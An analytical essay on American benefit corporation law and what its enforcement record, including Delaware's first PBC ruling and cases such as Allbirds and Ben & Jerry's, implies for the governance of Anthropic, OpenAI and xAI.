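# What the record of benefit corporations implies for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

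## What benefit status changes in the law

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. This duty comes from both the governing statute and the company's charter, the founding document it files with its state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a benefit corporation since 2021, and OpenAI Group, the commercial arm of the maker of ChatGPT, became one in October 2025. Elon Musk's xAI was a benefit corporation under Nevada law for about a year before becoming an ordinary company again in 2024, according to the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026).

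American company law is mostly state law, so the details of benefit status depend on where a company incorporates. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, from New York University's Grunin Center, counts 42 states that offer the benefit corporation form, plus the District of Columbia (a chart elsewhere in the survey gives 41). Its researchers confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records, excluding Delaware, where they found no public list. That is a large gap, because most listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as are Anthropic and OpenAI Group. Delaware introduced its version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), on 1 August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). The form was little used for some years, but by 2026 the law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counted nearly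 two dozen Delaware PBCs that were publicly listed or planned to be.

A "B Corp" is a company of any legal form that the nonprofit B Lab has certified as meeting its social and environmental standards. Benefit status comes instead from state law and the company's own charter, so a company can have either without the other.

### The Delaware statute

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law set the rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is also subject to the rest of that law, except where these sections impose additional or different requirements.

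Section 362 requires the charter to include a purpose clause naming one or more specific public benefits the company will promote. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders (Delaware's word for shareholders). Anthropic's clause, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Christopher Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, objects that aims this vague can justify almost any course of action. He has a point about the drafting, since a board could cite Anthropic's wording in favour of either releasing a powerful model or holding it back. The statute calls for a "specific" benefit but gives no official the job of deciding whether a clause is specific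 enough.

Under the balancing duty in Section 365(a), the board must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the purpose clause. The duty is mandatory ("shall manage or direct") and applies to the whole business, including decisions that have little to do with the stated mission. The statute does not assign weights to the three, rank the public benefit above profit, or set a minimum that either must receive.

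Much therefore depends on how closely a court reviews the balance a board has struck, and section 365(b) makes that review light. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed and disinterested, and if a person of "ordinary, sound judgment" could approve what they decided. A judge who thinks the balance is poor, or even foolish, must still let it stand if some sensible person could have approved it.

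The requirement that directors be "disinterested" is also weaker than it sounds. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. A founder with billions of dollars in shares can therefore count as disinterested when the board weighs revenue against safety.

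For almost thirteen years there was no written ruling on the duties of PBC directors. Nathan Cook, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, issued the first on 29 July 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), did not involve AI. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in January 2025 and about to break a promise to its lenders. Two of those lenders, investment funds that already held about a quarter of the stock, offered new money on condition that they could convert nearly $109 million of old debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 funding round, and the conversion would raise the two funds' stake to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked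 for other offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had written to object and to ask for a stockholder vote, but no vote was held.

Some of them sued, and Cook dismissed the case before trial. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They challenged whether it was informed only on price, arguing that it should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook reasoned that PBC directors have three interests to weigh, so a plaintiff must allege that they failed to inform themselves about those three, of which price is only one. Cook equated the sound-judgment test with the old doctrine of waste, which requires that a company received literally nothing for what it gave up, and MPower had received a loan.

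The ruling is limited evidence that the form protects a mission. Benefit status helped the directors defeat stockholders who wanted more money, and the court did not decide whether MPower had served its students well, because nobody had made a proper allegation about it. The plaintiffs belatedly argued that no balancing had taken place at all, but Cook answered that they could have demanded the company's internal records to find out and had not. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) advise boards to record in the minutes that they considered each interest.

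Money damages are even less likely. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance by directors with no conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the charter says otherwise. Cook did not have to decide the point but thought the provision would probably defeat a claim of bad faith against independent directors. A successful plaintiff might therefore get a court order but no money, which could discourage people from funding a lawsuit.

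Section 366 gives stockholders some of the information they need before they can complain. At least every two years, the company must send them a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. Marquis criticizes Delaware for not requiring measurable standards or independent assessment. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the board must adopt standards and report facts based on them. But the board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses its own success. The company need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. They may also require more frequent statements or an outside standard.

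Section 367 limits standing, the legal right to bring this lawsuit, to stockholders who alone or together hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

For AI developers, the gap between those thresholds is very large. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, before it listed. At that value, a group of stockholders would have needed about $19.3 billion of stock to sue over the balancing duty. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the threshold dropped to $2 million, nearly ten thousand times less. Many pension funds could easily meet that, and so could a fair number of individuals.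 OpenAI was still private in July 2026, so the higher threshold applied. Gadinis put the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, at about 26% of the shares, worth some $130 billion. That implies a company worth $500 billion and a threshold of about $10 billion.

### Leaving the form

A company that finds the balancing duty inconvenient can also stop being a PBC, and Delaware has made this easier. Section 363 of the 2019 Delaware Code, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding stock for an ordinary corporation to become a PBC or for a PBC to stop being one. Legislators removed both requirements in 2020. What remains of section 363 bars a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC.

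A company can now drop the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a simple majority of the stock approves. The investment firm Variant stresses this weakness in *AI Governance*. A charter can require a larger majority, but the statute no longer does. In most companies, the stockholders who make up that majority also have the most to gain from voting out the mission.

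Delaware amends its corporation law regularly, but the history notes in the Delaware Code show no change to the PBC sections since the 2020 act. A 2025 act rewrote section 144, which protects transactions involving a conflict of interest if disinterested directors or stockholders approve them properly. Greco and Guarnera point out that it covers PBCs as well as ordinary corporations, so PBC boards have a second protection in some disputes. Cook indicated that it would almost certainly have protected MPower's committee too. The governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026) into law on 10 June. It changes only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger in *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The change to section 242, which governs charter amendments, concerns votes on the number of shares a company may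 issue.

### What an ordinary board may already do

A company does not need benefit status to spend money on safety, although the legal goal of an ordinary Delaware corporation sounds narrow. Its directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for the stockholders, and Cook, quoting earlier decisions, adds that they may consider other groups only as a means to that end.

In practice, courts seldom examine a board's decisions closely. Under the business judgment rule, they leave a decision alone if it was informed, disinterested and rational. A plaintiff who accuses directors of carelessness has to show gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Yosifon, a law professor at Santa Clara, writes that directors have no discretion over the company's goal but total discretion over how to pursue it (2026).

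If an ordinary AI company delayed a model by three months for extra testing and lost sales to a rival, a stockholder who sued over the delay would lose. The board could give a rational reason for it, which is that an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of the company's largest customers. Microsoft, which has no benefit status, had more than 400 people working on responsible AI by early 2025, according to Gadinis, and its internal review of sensitive uses had handled over 900 submissions.

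Ordinary law even pushes slightly in this direction. Delaware boards have a duty of oversight, which requires them to maintain systems for monitoring risks critical to the business. A board that makes no attempt to do so breaches its duty of loyalty. Gadinis argues that harm to users is becoming such a risk for AI companies, and cites a Los Angeles jury that in March 2026 found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager. His argument is stronger for harms that lead to verdicts against the company than for a catastrophe that no court would survive to judge. By his summary, the duty requires boards to pay attention to risks but does not specify what they must conclude, so a board that has examined a risk closely may still decide to take it.

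The law mainly limits the reasons ordinary directors can act on. They cannot set out to benefit humanity as an end in itself at the stockholders' lasting expense, and a board that openly announced such a plan would risk a lawsuit. A PBC's directors can record that aim in the minutes. The difference should matter most where caution has no plausible payoff for the company, such as in permanently shelving a profitable product whose dangers fall entirely on outsiders. Even there, an ordinary board with a good lawyer could often find a business reason, so the two kinds of company may behave much alike from day to day.

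### When someone offers to buy the company

Ordinary law does require directors to focus on price when they sell a company. In the *Revlon* case of 1986, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Courts also examine these directors' conduct more closely than usual, applying a standard called enhanced scrutiny to decide whether they acted reasonably.

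Gadinis illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), he imagines that Twitter's directors thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square. Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that "it would be against their fiduciary duties to not sell to Elon". Gadinis says a benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI* (Levine, 2025) similarly reports that the directors and their bankers considered only whether about $44 billion was more than Twitter would otherwise be worth.

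Jeffrey Gordon (2022), in *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*, disagrees about the law. Writing after the board had accepted Musk's offer, he argued that it was not obliged to sell to him, and certainly not without vetting his plans and binding him to specific terms on how he would run the site. The answer depends largely on timing. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, says in a passage Cook quotes that the duty to take the highest price falls on a board that has *decided* to sell control. Until then, an ordinary board has more room to refuse than Gadinis's example suggests, although refusing a very generous offer is uncomfortable and invites litigation. Once the board has decided to sell, it may not choose a lower bidder for being a better steward.

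Benefit status removes that last constraint. Before 2026 this was only an educated guess. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Professor Dammann was "fairly confident" that *Revlon* did not apply to PBCs. The court in *Cook* has now held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue price alone, because such a duty would contradict their duty to balance. It left open whether courts should still apply some form of enhanced scrutiny and ask if the balance fell within the range of reasonableness. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have significant protection.

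So if Twitter had had a benefit charter, it could have turned Musk down and defended the decision on public grounds, but it could also have sold to him. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders Under the Bus* (2026), a case study of the sale, finds support for the view that corporate leaders have incentives to serve other groups only as far as doing so serves shareholder value, and that mission statements are mostly for show. A benefit charter would have removed the directors' legal excuse for considering only the price, without changing those incentives.

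### A permission or a duty

Section 365(a) is written as a command, but section 365(b) says directors owe no duty under it to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. A user harmed by a model therefore has no claim under these sections, and neither does the wider public, even though Anthropic's purpose clause refers to humanity. Stockholders who can sue still face the sound-judgment test. That test gives an excellent defence to a PBC's board that gives up a billion dollars of revenue to keep a dangerous model off the market, and much the same defence to a board that releases the model.

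Michael Dorff, who wrote a book on the form, calls the benefit statutes good tools for reinforcement but not for enforcement. Joo (2026), who quotes him in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, agrees with the description but is less optimistic about its implications. Reinforcement helps directors who already care about the mission, since they no longer have to present every cautious decision as a business case. It does little about directors who do not care, or who stop caring once large sums are at stake.

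Companies can write stronger terms into their own charters. Section 365(c) allows a charter to treat a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith, which would put directors' own money at risk. OpenAI's charter goes beyond the statute in another way, by requiring directors to put the mission before stockholders' interests in decisions on safety and security. The coalition Not For Private Gain considered this term the most important gain from the company's negotiations with two state attorneys general (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Such a term binds directors only if someone has both the power to enforce it and a reason to do so.

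## Who enforces the duties of ordinary benefit corporations

Most states rely on a benefit corporation's shareholders to enforce its duties. Outsiders can rarely see how well a board balances the interests it must weigh, because boards do this in private. They can check the duty to report much more easily, by seeing whether the company has published a report.

### Missing reports

Most state laws follow a model statute with stricter reporting rules than Delaware's. A company must report every year on how it pursued the public benefit and what got in the way, and must assess itself against a standard written by an outside body. It must post the report on its website or, if it has no website, give a copy to anyone who asks, but the report does not need an audit.

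Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, counted how many companies complied. In July 2014 he looked for reports from benefit corporations formed in 2012 or earlier in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. He chose those states because their laws were old enough and they made formation dates freely available. State records gave him 123 companies, of which 23 had dissolved, merged or gone inactive. Of the remaining 100, 76 had websites, and he checked every page of each. He contacted the other 24 by email or LinkedIn, and did so within one week because he worried that companies would hear about the study and hurriedly write a report.

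Murray found eight reports, five in California and three in New York. Only two of the 24 companies without websites replied, and both admitted they had never produced a report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply raises the compliance rate only to about 10%. Murray had expected between 30% and 60%.

The sample is small and comes from the first years of the form, when even many corporate lawyers had not heard of it. But the youngest company was about eighteen months old, so nearly all of them should have had a report. Some failures to report look innocent. One manager told Murray that her company had not written a report because it was still running a pilot and had no revenue. She was apparently unaware that the law makes no exception for this. Larger companies such as the clothing maker Patagonia did report. The quality of the reports is a separate problem. Seven of the eight companies used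 B Lab's standard, but Murray also came across a company that named "John Franco", apparently a person, as its outside standard.

Five years later, Wilburn and Wilburn (2019, *Benefit Corporations*) searched the websites of 1,530 benefit corporations, a sample more than twelve times as large. Most had no published report and many had no website. The excellent reports came from companies that had focused on social responsibility before they adopted the form, or that had B Corp certification. This suggests the legal duty changed little, because the companies that reported well were already inclined to. The study may slightly understate compliance, since some of its companies came from a list kept by Minnesota, where companies file their reports with the state and may not post them online.

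None of the four states Murray studied required companies to file their benefit reports with the state, and none set a penalty for failing to write one. A shareholder could in theory have sued.

A few states, including Minnesota, are tougher. According to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*, a company that files its annual report late immediately loses its benefit status and must pay $540 to regain it by mail. Murray objects that a company could escape its obligations by skipping the report, without the shareholder vote it would otherwise need. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) partly addresses this by letting shareholders demand fair value for their shares if the failure was intentional, though Murray thinks intent would be very hard to prove.

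New Hampshire's law goes further and provides for dissolving a company that fails to report. In practice, a company that misses two reports receives a notice of *potential* dissolution, according to a state official cited in NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle*. The same article describes businesses that became benefit corporations by accident because the state's forms were confusing. Some companies that fail to report may therefore not know that they are required to.

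High reporting compliance need not cost much. Britain has a comparable form, the community interest company, with its own regulator. Murray cites more than 10,000 such companies and a reporting rate of nearly 100%, achieved by a part-time regulator with six staff and a budget under £300,000, or less than £30 per company. But collecting reports is the easy part of the job, and a high reporting rate doesn't show that the reports are true.

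### The lawsuits

Outside Delaware, the usual legal remedy is a "benefit enforcement proceeding", a special lawsuit over a company's failure to pursue its public benefit or to obey the statute. California's *Corporations Code section 14623* lets the company itself bring one. It also lets a shareholder, a director or an owner of at least 5% of the company's parent sue on the company's behalf, and the company's articles or bylaws can add others to this list. The company does not have to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit, but a court can make it repay the plaintiff's costs if it broke the law without justification. In Massachusetts, the General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* bars any other kind of claim over these duties.

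There may never have been a ruling in a benefit enforcement proceeding. A search for such rulings on 6 December 2026 returned only the statutes that create the proceedings. The search could have missed complaints that settled, that the plaintiffs withdrew, or that ended in an unpublished order. Still, the first of these laws are more than a decade old, and a judgment against a company for neglecting its public benefit would have attracted attention from lawyers.

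Delaware has had one such case, *Drakes Landing*, which concerned the student lender MPower. The plaintiffs held roughly 30% of the company (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*) and sued in August 2025. The court dismissed the case within a year and barred them from filing it again. The same December search found no report of an appeal.

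No court appears to have decided, on the evidence, whether a benefit corporation served its stated purpose. The only plaintiffs to get a written decision were complaining about money.

They also sued the two investment funds that had demanded the deal, for helping the directors breach their duties. That claim failed because, under section 365(b), directors who meet the test are "deemed" to have satisfied their duties, so there is no breach for an investor to have helped with. Glover and Korn note that two other common protections for Delaware directors lack this wording and may allow such a claim. An investor who pushes a PBC's board toward a bad deal can thus benefit from the board's protection, at least where the directors who approve it are independent.

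Glover and Korn rightly warn against reading too much into the decision. The plaintiffs conceded that the directors had not been grossly negligent. A complaint would have been harder to dismiss if it had quoted board minutes in which nobody mentioned students. The ruling also does not decide what a controlling stockholder owes the other stockholders, which could matter a lot at a company with a dominant founder.

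Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerns the mission of a company that is now a PBC, but it does not add to the count because it rests on a charity's promises, not on the balancing duty. As the Grunin Center describes it, Musk asked the court to unwind the conversion and return the gains to charity, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit he helped fund.

### Why shareholders have little reason to sue

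If a shareholder who owns 2% of a company wins an order forcing it to spend $10 million on a public benefit it had neglected, her share of the cost is $200,000. She may also have to pay her lawyers, and most of the benefit goes to people who own no stock. Winning leaves her worse off than losing or not suing would.

A shareholder's lawyers have little reason to encourage her to sue. In ordinary shareholder litigation they often work for a share of whatever they recover, so if a case can only produce a court order, they have to be paid some other way. Murray expects the ban on damages to make these suits both rarer and less effective. He adds that directors may behave better if they fear public criticism from a judge, but that this fear fades if nobody sues.

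The other people who can sue are not much more likely to enforce these duties. A director who sued would be challenging her own board's decision, and the directors whose conduct is in question normally control the company's own lawsuits.

A company's customers, workers and neighbours have the strongest motive to enforce its duties, but they have no standing to sue. Murray makes this point about the two companies that admitted to him in writing that they had no report. A customer with that admission could not have acted on it. In California, a company could fix this itself by giving its employees or users the right to sue, but it is hard to see why many founders would accept the risk of more lawsuits.

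Two things might weaken this argument. Florida lets courts award legal costs to shareholders who expose a missing report, which makes a suit less expensive but still not profitable. Impact investors, who want social results as well as returns, are also becoming more common and might sue on principle. Murray allows that a credible threat from them could improve compliance even if they seldom sued. But the threat is weakest when the mission is most expensive, because suing then costs the investors most.

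### Whether silence means compliance

A defender of benefit corporations could say that nobody sues because directors are doing what they promised. Companies that choose this status mostly do so because they care about the purpose, and those that fall short may answer to customers and staff long before they answer to a judge. Erik Trojian of B Lab told Murray that the market would punish companies with weak reports. Murray replies that if public pressure were enough, the statutes would be unnecessary. That doesn't quite follow, since a legal duty could give the public something to hold a company to. He is more convincing when he adds that a norm probably needs at least occasional enforcement to become strong.

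More than nine in ten of the companies Murray studied appeared to be breaking the law on reporting, and there is no sign that anyone sued any of them over it. The absence of lawsuits over reporting therefore did not mean that companies were complying. This does not show that they neglected their missions. A two-person firm can do a lot of good without writing it up, and the studies of reporting did not measure how the companies treated anyone.

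Better evidence would start with the boards' records. Stockholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect them, and if several sets of minutes showed no sign of balancing and nobody sued, the cost of suing would more likely be the reason. Researchers could also compare states. If reports and lawsuits were much more common where the law repays a successful shareholder's costs, that would suggest expense discourages them elsewhere. Minnesota revokes the benefit corporation status of companies that do not file, so those left on its list will always seem to be complying. The useful number is how many lose the status each year.

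The most direct test would compare benefit corporations with similar ordinary companies on things that matter to outsiders, such as the share of workers who earn a living wage. Murray suggests that companies commit to a few such measures for about five years so that readers can see a trend. The statutes let companies describe their good works in whatever terms they like. Outsiders could not repeat his 2014 study in Delaware, because the state has no public list of PBCs and does not require them to publish reports.

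### What carries over to AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI Group depend on the same kind of plaintiff as any other PBC, a stockholder whose lawsuit, if it succeeded, would lower the value of her own shares. Their purpose clauses are also at least as hard to litigate as those of other PBCs. A lender to foreign students could in principle count the students it had helped, but a court would struggle to measure whether an AI model serves "humanity".

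Some ordinary benefit corporations may fail to report because they do not know they have to or lack the money. A quarter of the active companies in Murray's study had no website. A large AI developer has a legal department, so neither excuse would be believable, and its failure to report would be much stronger evidence of its priorities.

These companies also get far more attention from the press, their staff and governments, and some of it has had more effect than any benefit lawsuit. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days. But pressure from staff does not always favour caution. The signers said the board had undermined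 OpenAI's mission, and they rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety.

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed two of them not to object before its nonprofit could restructure the business. Most benefit corporations face no such review. The Grunin Center thinks the terms the attorneys general obtained owe as much to OpenAI's size and visibility as to any regular system of enforcement, and that smaller companies that drift from their missions are unlikely to attract the same scrutiny. Even a large PBC may avoid it if it was never controlled by a charity, because attorneys general have no comparable leverage over such a company.

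## What investors and buyers did to companies with a stated mission

Shareholders rarely sue over a neglected mission, but they can influence it more directly. They provide the money, elect the directors, vote on changes to the charter, and can sell the company to a buyer with other plans.

### Whether venture capital avoids the form

Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found in *The Future or Fancy?* that 295 Delaware PBCs raised a total of just over $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. They got a list of the state's PBCs from Delaware's Secretary of State and searched for outside investment in each one. Many people had expected PBCs to struggle for funding because a venture capital fund owes its own investors a return.

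Nine of the ten investors whose rounds added up to the most money were ordinary profit-seeking firms, including Google Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and SoftBank. But ten companies received more than half of the money, and the insurer Lemonade alone raised about $480 million.

The researchers then looked at how much the same investment firms had put into ordinary startups, which gave them nearly 22,000 rounds for comparison. The median round was $2 million for a PBC and $2.9 million for another startup. The gap was much wider among mature companies:

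| Stage of funding | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other startups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or incubator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

PBCs still raised less after the researchers controlled for each company's age, industry and stage and for the year of the deal. But they did not raise money at earlier stages than other startups, so these investors were apparently willing to keep funding PBCs as they grew, though in smaller amounts.

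That looks like caution among investors, but the study cannot separate it from founders' preferences. A founder who cares about a mission may want to sell less of the company, and a snack maker may need less capital than a software firm that hopes to dominate a market. The later-stage figure for PBCs rests on only 75 rounds. The comparison could also understate resistance, because it leaves out investors that had never backed a PBC, including any that refuse to.

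Dorff and colleagues conclude that benefit status is a secondary factor for investors. Venture funds make most of their money from the few companies that grow explosively, so a fund that finds one may accept an awkward legal form, much as it would accept a smaller stake. The mission may also cost little. A company can donate some of its employees' time or buy carbon offsets, which sold for an average of $3.30 a ton in 2015. Sometimes the mission helps sales, which may be why PBCs that sell to consumers raised about $13.7 million each, roughly twice as much as other PBCs.

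Investors tolerate the public benefit corporation form when the mission costs them little, but this is weak evidence of what they would do if the mission became expensive. They also keep the means to act. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, find that the form requires a social purpose but otherwise does little to change who controls a company.

### How shareholders voted on the form

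In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared that companies should serve all their stakeholders. *Purpose Proposals* describes how some shareholders then asked boards to formalize that commitment, and a few proposed conversion to a PBC. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* covers 15 companies that faced such a proposal in 2021. All 15 boards recommended voting against it, and one of their objections was the cost of conversion. Support was typically 1% to 3%, and the highest was nearly 12%, at the review site Yelp.

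Veeva Systems, which sells cloud software to drug companies, had the opposite result in January 2021, when it became the first listed company whose shareholders voted to convert to a PBC. According to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the board had formed a committee to study the idea the previous September and consulted shareholders and customers before going further. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders were in favour, including the vast majority of its largest ones. Cooley PubCo (2021), a legal blog, asked whether shareholders liked PBCs more than people had assumed.

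The difference probably has more to do with board support, since Veeva's board wanted the change and the other 15 boards opposed it. Veeva's founder and chief executive, Peter Gassner, also held a large block of shares with ten votes each. Veeva's stated purpose, to make its customers' industries more productive and create good jobs, is so close to its ordinary business that shareholders gave up very little.

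Veeva also benefited from the 2020 change to Delaware's voting rules. Until 2015, the state required approval from 90% of outstanding shares for a conversion, according to *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024).

Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) use their charters to make giving up PBC status harder than the statute does. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann 2024) examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that were publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding those that had listed by merging with a shell company. Only four required more than a simple majority to end the status or change the stated benefit. The drafters of most of the others knew they could require more, because 13 of the other 15 charters did so for other provisions, which made those provisions harder to change than the mission was to remove.

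Nine of the 19 companies had dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually founders, more votes per share. Dammann counts these as a possible protection, since a founder with enough votes can resist investors who want to abandon the mission. He also found that companies with more experienced law firms had made stronger commitments, so a wealthy AI developer would have an advantage if its founders wanted a strong charter.

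### Laureate and Allbirds

Laureate Education, which runs private universities, was the only publicly traded PBC before 2020, according to Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?*. It became a PBC in 2015, while a group of buyout investors led by the private equity firm KKR controlled it, and the group still held most of the votes after Laureate listed in 2017. Over the next few years Laureate sold most of its universities. In 2021 it sold Walden University, its online American school, for about $1.5 billion, and returned much of the money from these sales to shareholders.

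Laureate did all this as a PBC. The sales may have been good or bad for students, and a university can do well under a new owner. But private equity investors usually want to sell assets and take out cash within a few years, and benefit status did not noticeably hinder them. Dorff and colleagues thought Laureate's adoption of the form showed that at least some large investors did not mind it, and the company's later history suggests those investors had little reason to object.

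Allbirds, the maker of wool sneakers, gave up its benefit corporation status. Its charter named environmental conservation as its public benefit, and its chief executive had called the form a "win-win" for shareholders and the environment. Early backers included Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Tiger Global. The company was once worth more than $4 billion, but its shoe business lost money, and in March 2026 it agreed to sell the business and the brand for $39 million. It was days from closing when it announced on 15 April that it would move into AI computing infrastructure. Bloomberg Law's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026) reported that its shares rose 582% that day.

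An institutional investor agreed to finance Allbirds' new computing business by buying up to $50 million of notes, a form of debt that it could convert into shares. The notes paid 12% interest, and the investor could choose whether to buy any beyond the first $5.25 million. The board then asked shareholders to end the company's benefit status. In the *Proxy Statement* (2026), the directors explained that computing would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation" and cited the status's possible effect on the company's ability to raise money.

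Allbirds had both of the protections that Dammann looked for: ending its benefit corporation status required two-thirds of all the voting power, and the company had dual-class shares. But its 2.5 million Class B shares carried ten votes each, or about 80% of the total, so their holders could approve the change alone. At the meeting on 3 June, shareholders cast 26,898,660 votes for the change and 28,038 against (Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026)). If all the Class B holders voted in favour, only about a quarter of the Class A shares joined them, and nearly all the rest did not vote. Later that month the company dropped the status and renamed itself Smartbird, as Stocktwits' *BIRD Stock To Finally Take Flight?* reported.

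Allbirds had run out of profitable ways to sell shoes, and an ordinary shoe company would probably have ended up in the same place, so it would be unfair to blame the legal form for the end of the mission. The case does show that dual-class shares can protect a mission from outsiders but also let insiders end it easily once they no longer want it.

### Etsy and Ben & Jerry's

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, never had benefit status. B Lab certified it in 2012, and it kept the certification when it went public in 2015. It had one class of shares, so its founders and managers had no special voting power. In May 2017 Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock, publicly criticized Etsy's spending and called for changes. The board replaced the chief executive that month, and by the end of June the company had announced layoffs of about a fifth of its staff.

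B Lab required certified companies to adopt benefit corporation status where their state offered it. As its deadline approached, Etsy let its certification lapse instead of converting. At the time, conversion required approval from two-thirds of outstanding shares, which would have been hard to get just after a shareholder campaign against the company's costs.

Benefit status might not have saved the old strategy. It would have given the directors a legal reason to resist the fund, but they already had wide discretion under the business judgment rule, and shareholders could still have voted them out. The investors also had a case for changing the strategy, because Etsy's share price rose more than tenfold by the end of 2020. Etsy did not abandon every social aim. In 2019 it began to offset the carbon emissions from its shipping, a relatively cheap commitment of the kind Dorff and colleagues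 describe.

Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract. Several companies wanted to buy the Vermont ice cream maker around 1999, and Unilever designed an unusual governance structure to make its bid stand out, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Further Support to Join Suit* (2026), a brief filed by one of the parties now suing. The 2000 merger agreement created a board with a majority of independent directors and let Unilever appoint one director of its own. Unilever owned the company, but it agreed not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).

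Ben & Jerry's relationship with Unilever broke down in 2021, after the brand said it would end its sales in the occupied West Bank. In 2022 they settled a dispute over the brand's trademark rights in Israel, but by 2024 they were back in court. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of censoring its statements on the war in Gaza, suppressing planned criticism of Donald Trump and removing a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied any censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

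In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake. New nine-year term limits, which counted time already served, forced out three Ben & Jerry's directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)). Ben & Jerry's side alleges that Magnum rewrote the bylaws so it could hold board meetings without any independent directors (ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026)).

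In August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, mainly because he held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement did not let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules for board members and sue in their own right over payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

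Dorff and colleagues list Ben & Jerry's among the established companies that have adopted benefit status, but that status would have done little to protect the company from its parent, because the parent was the shareholder.

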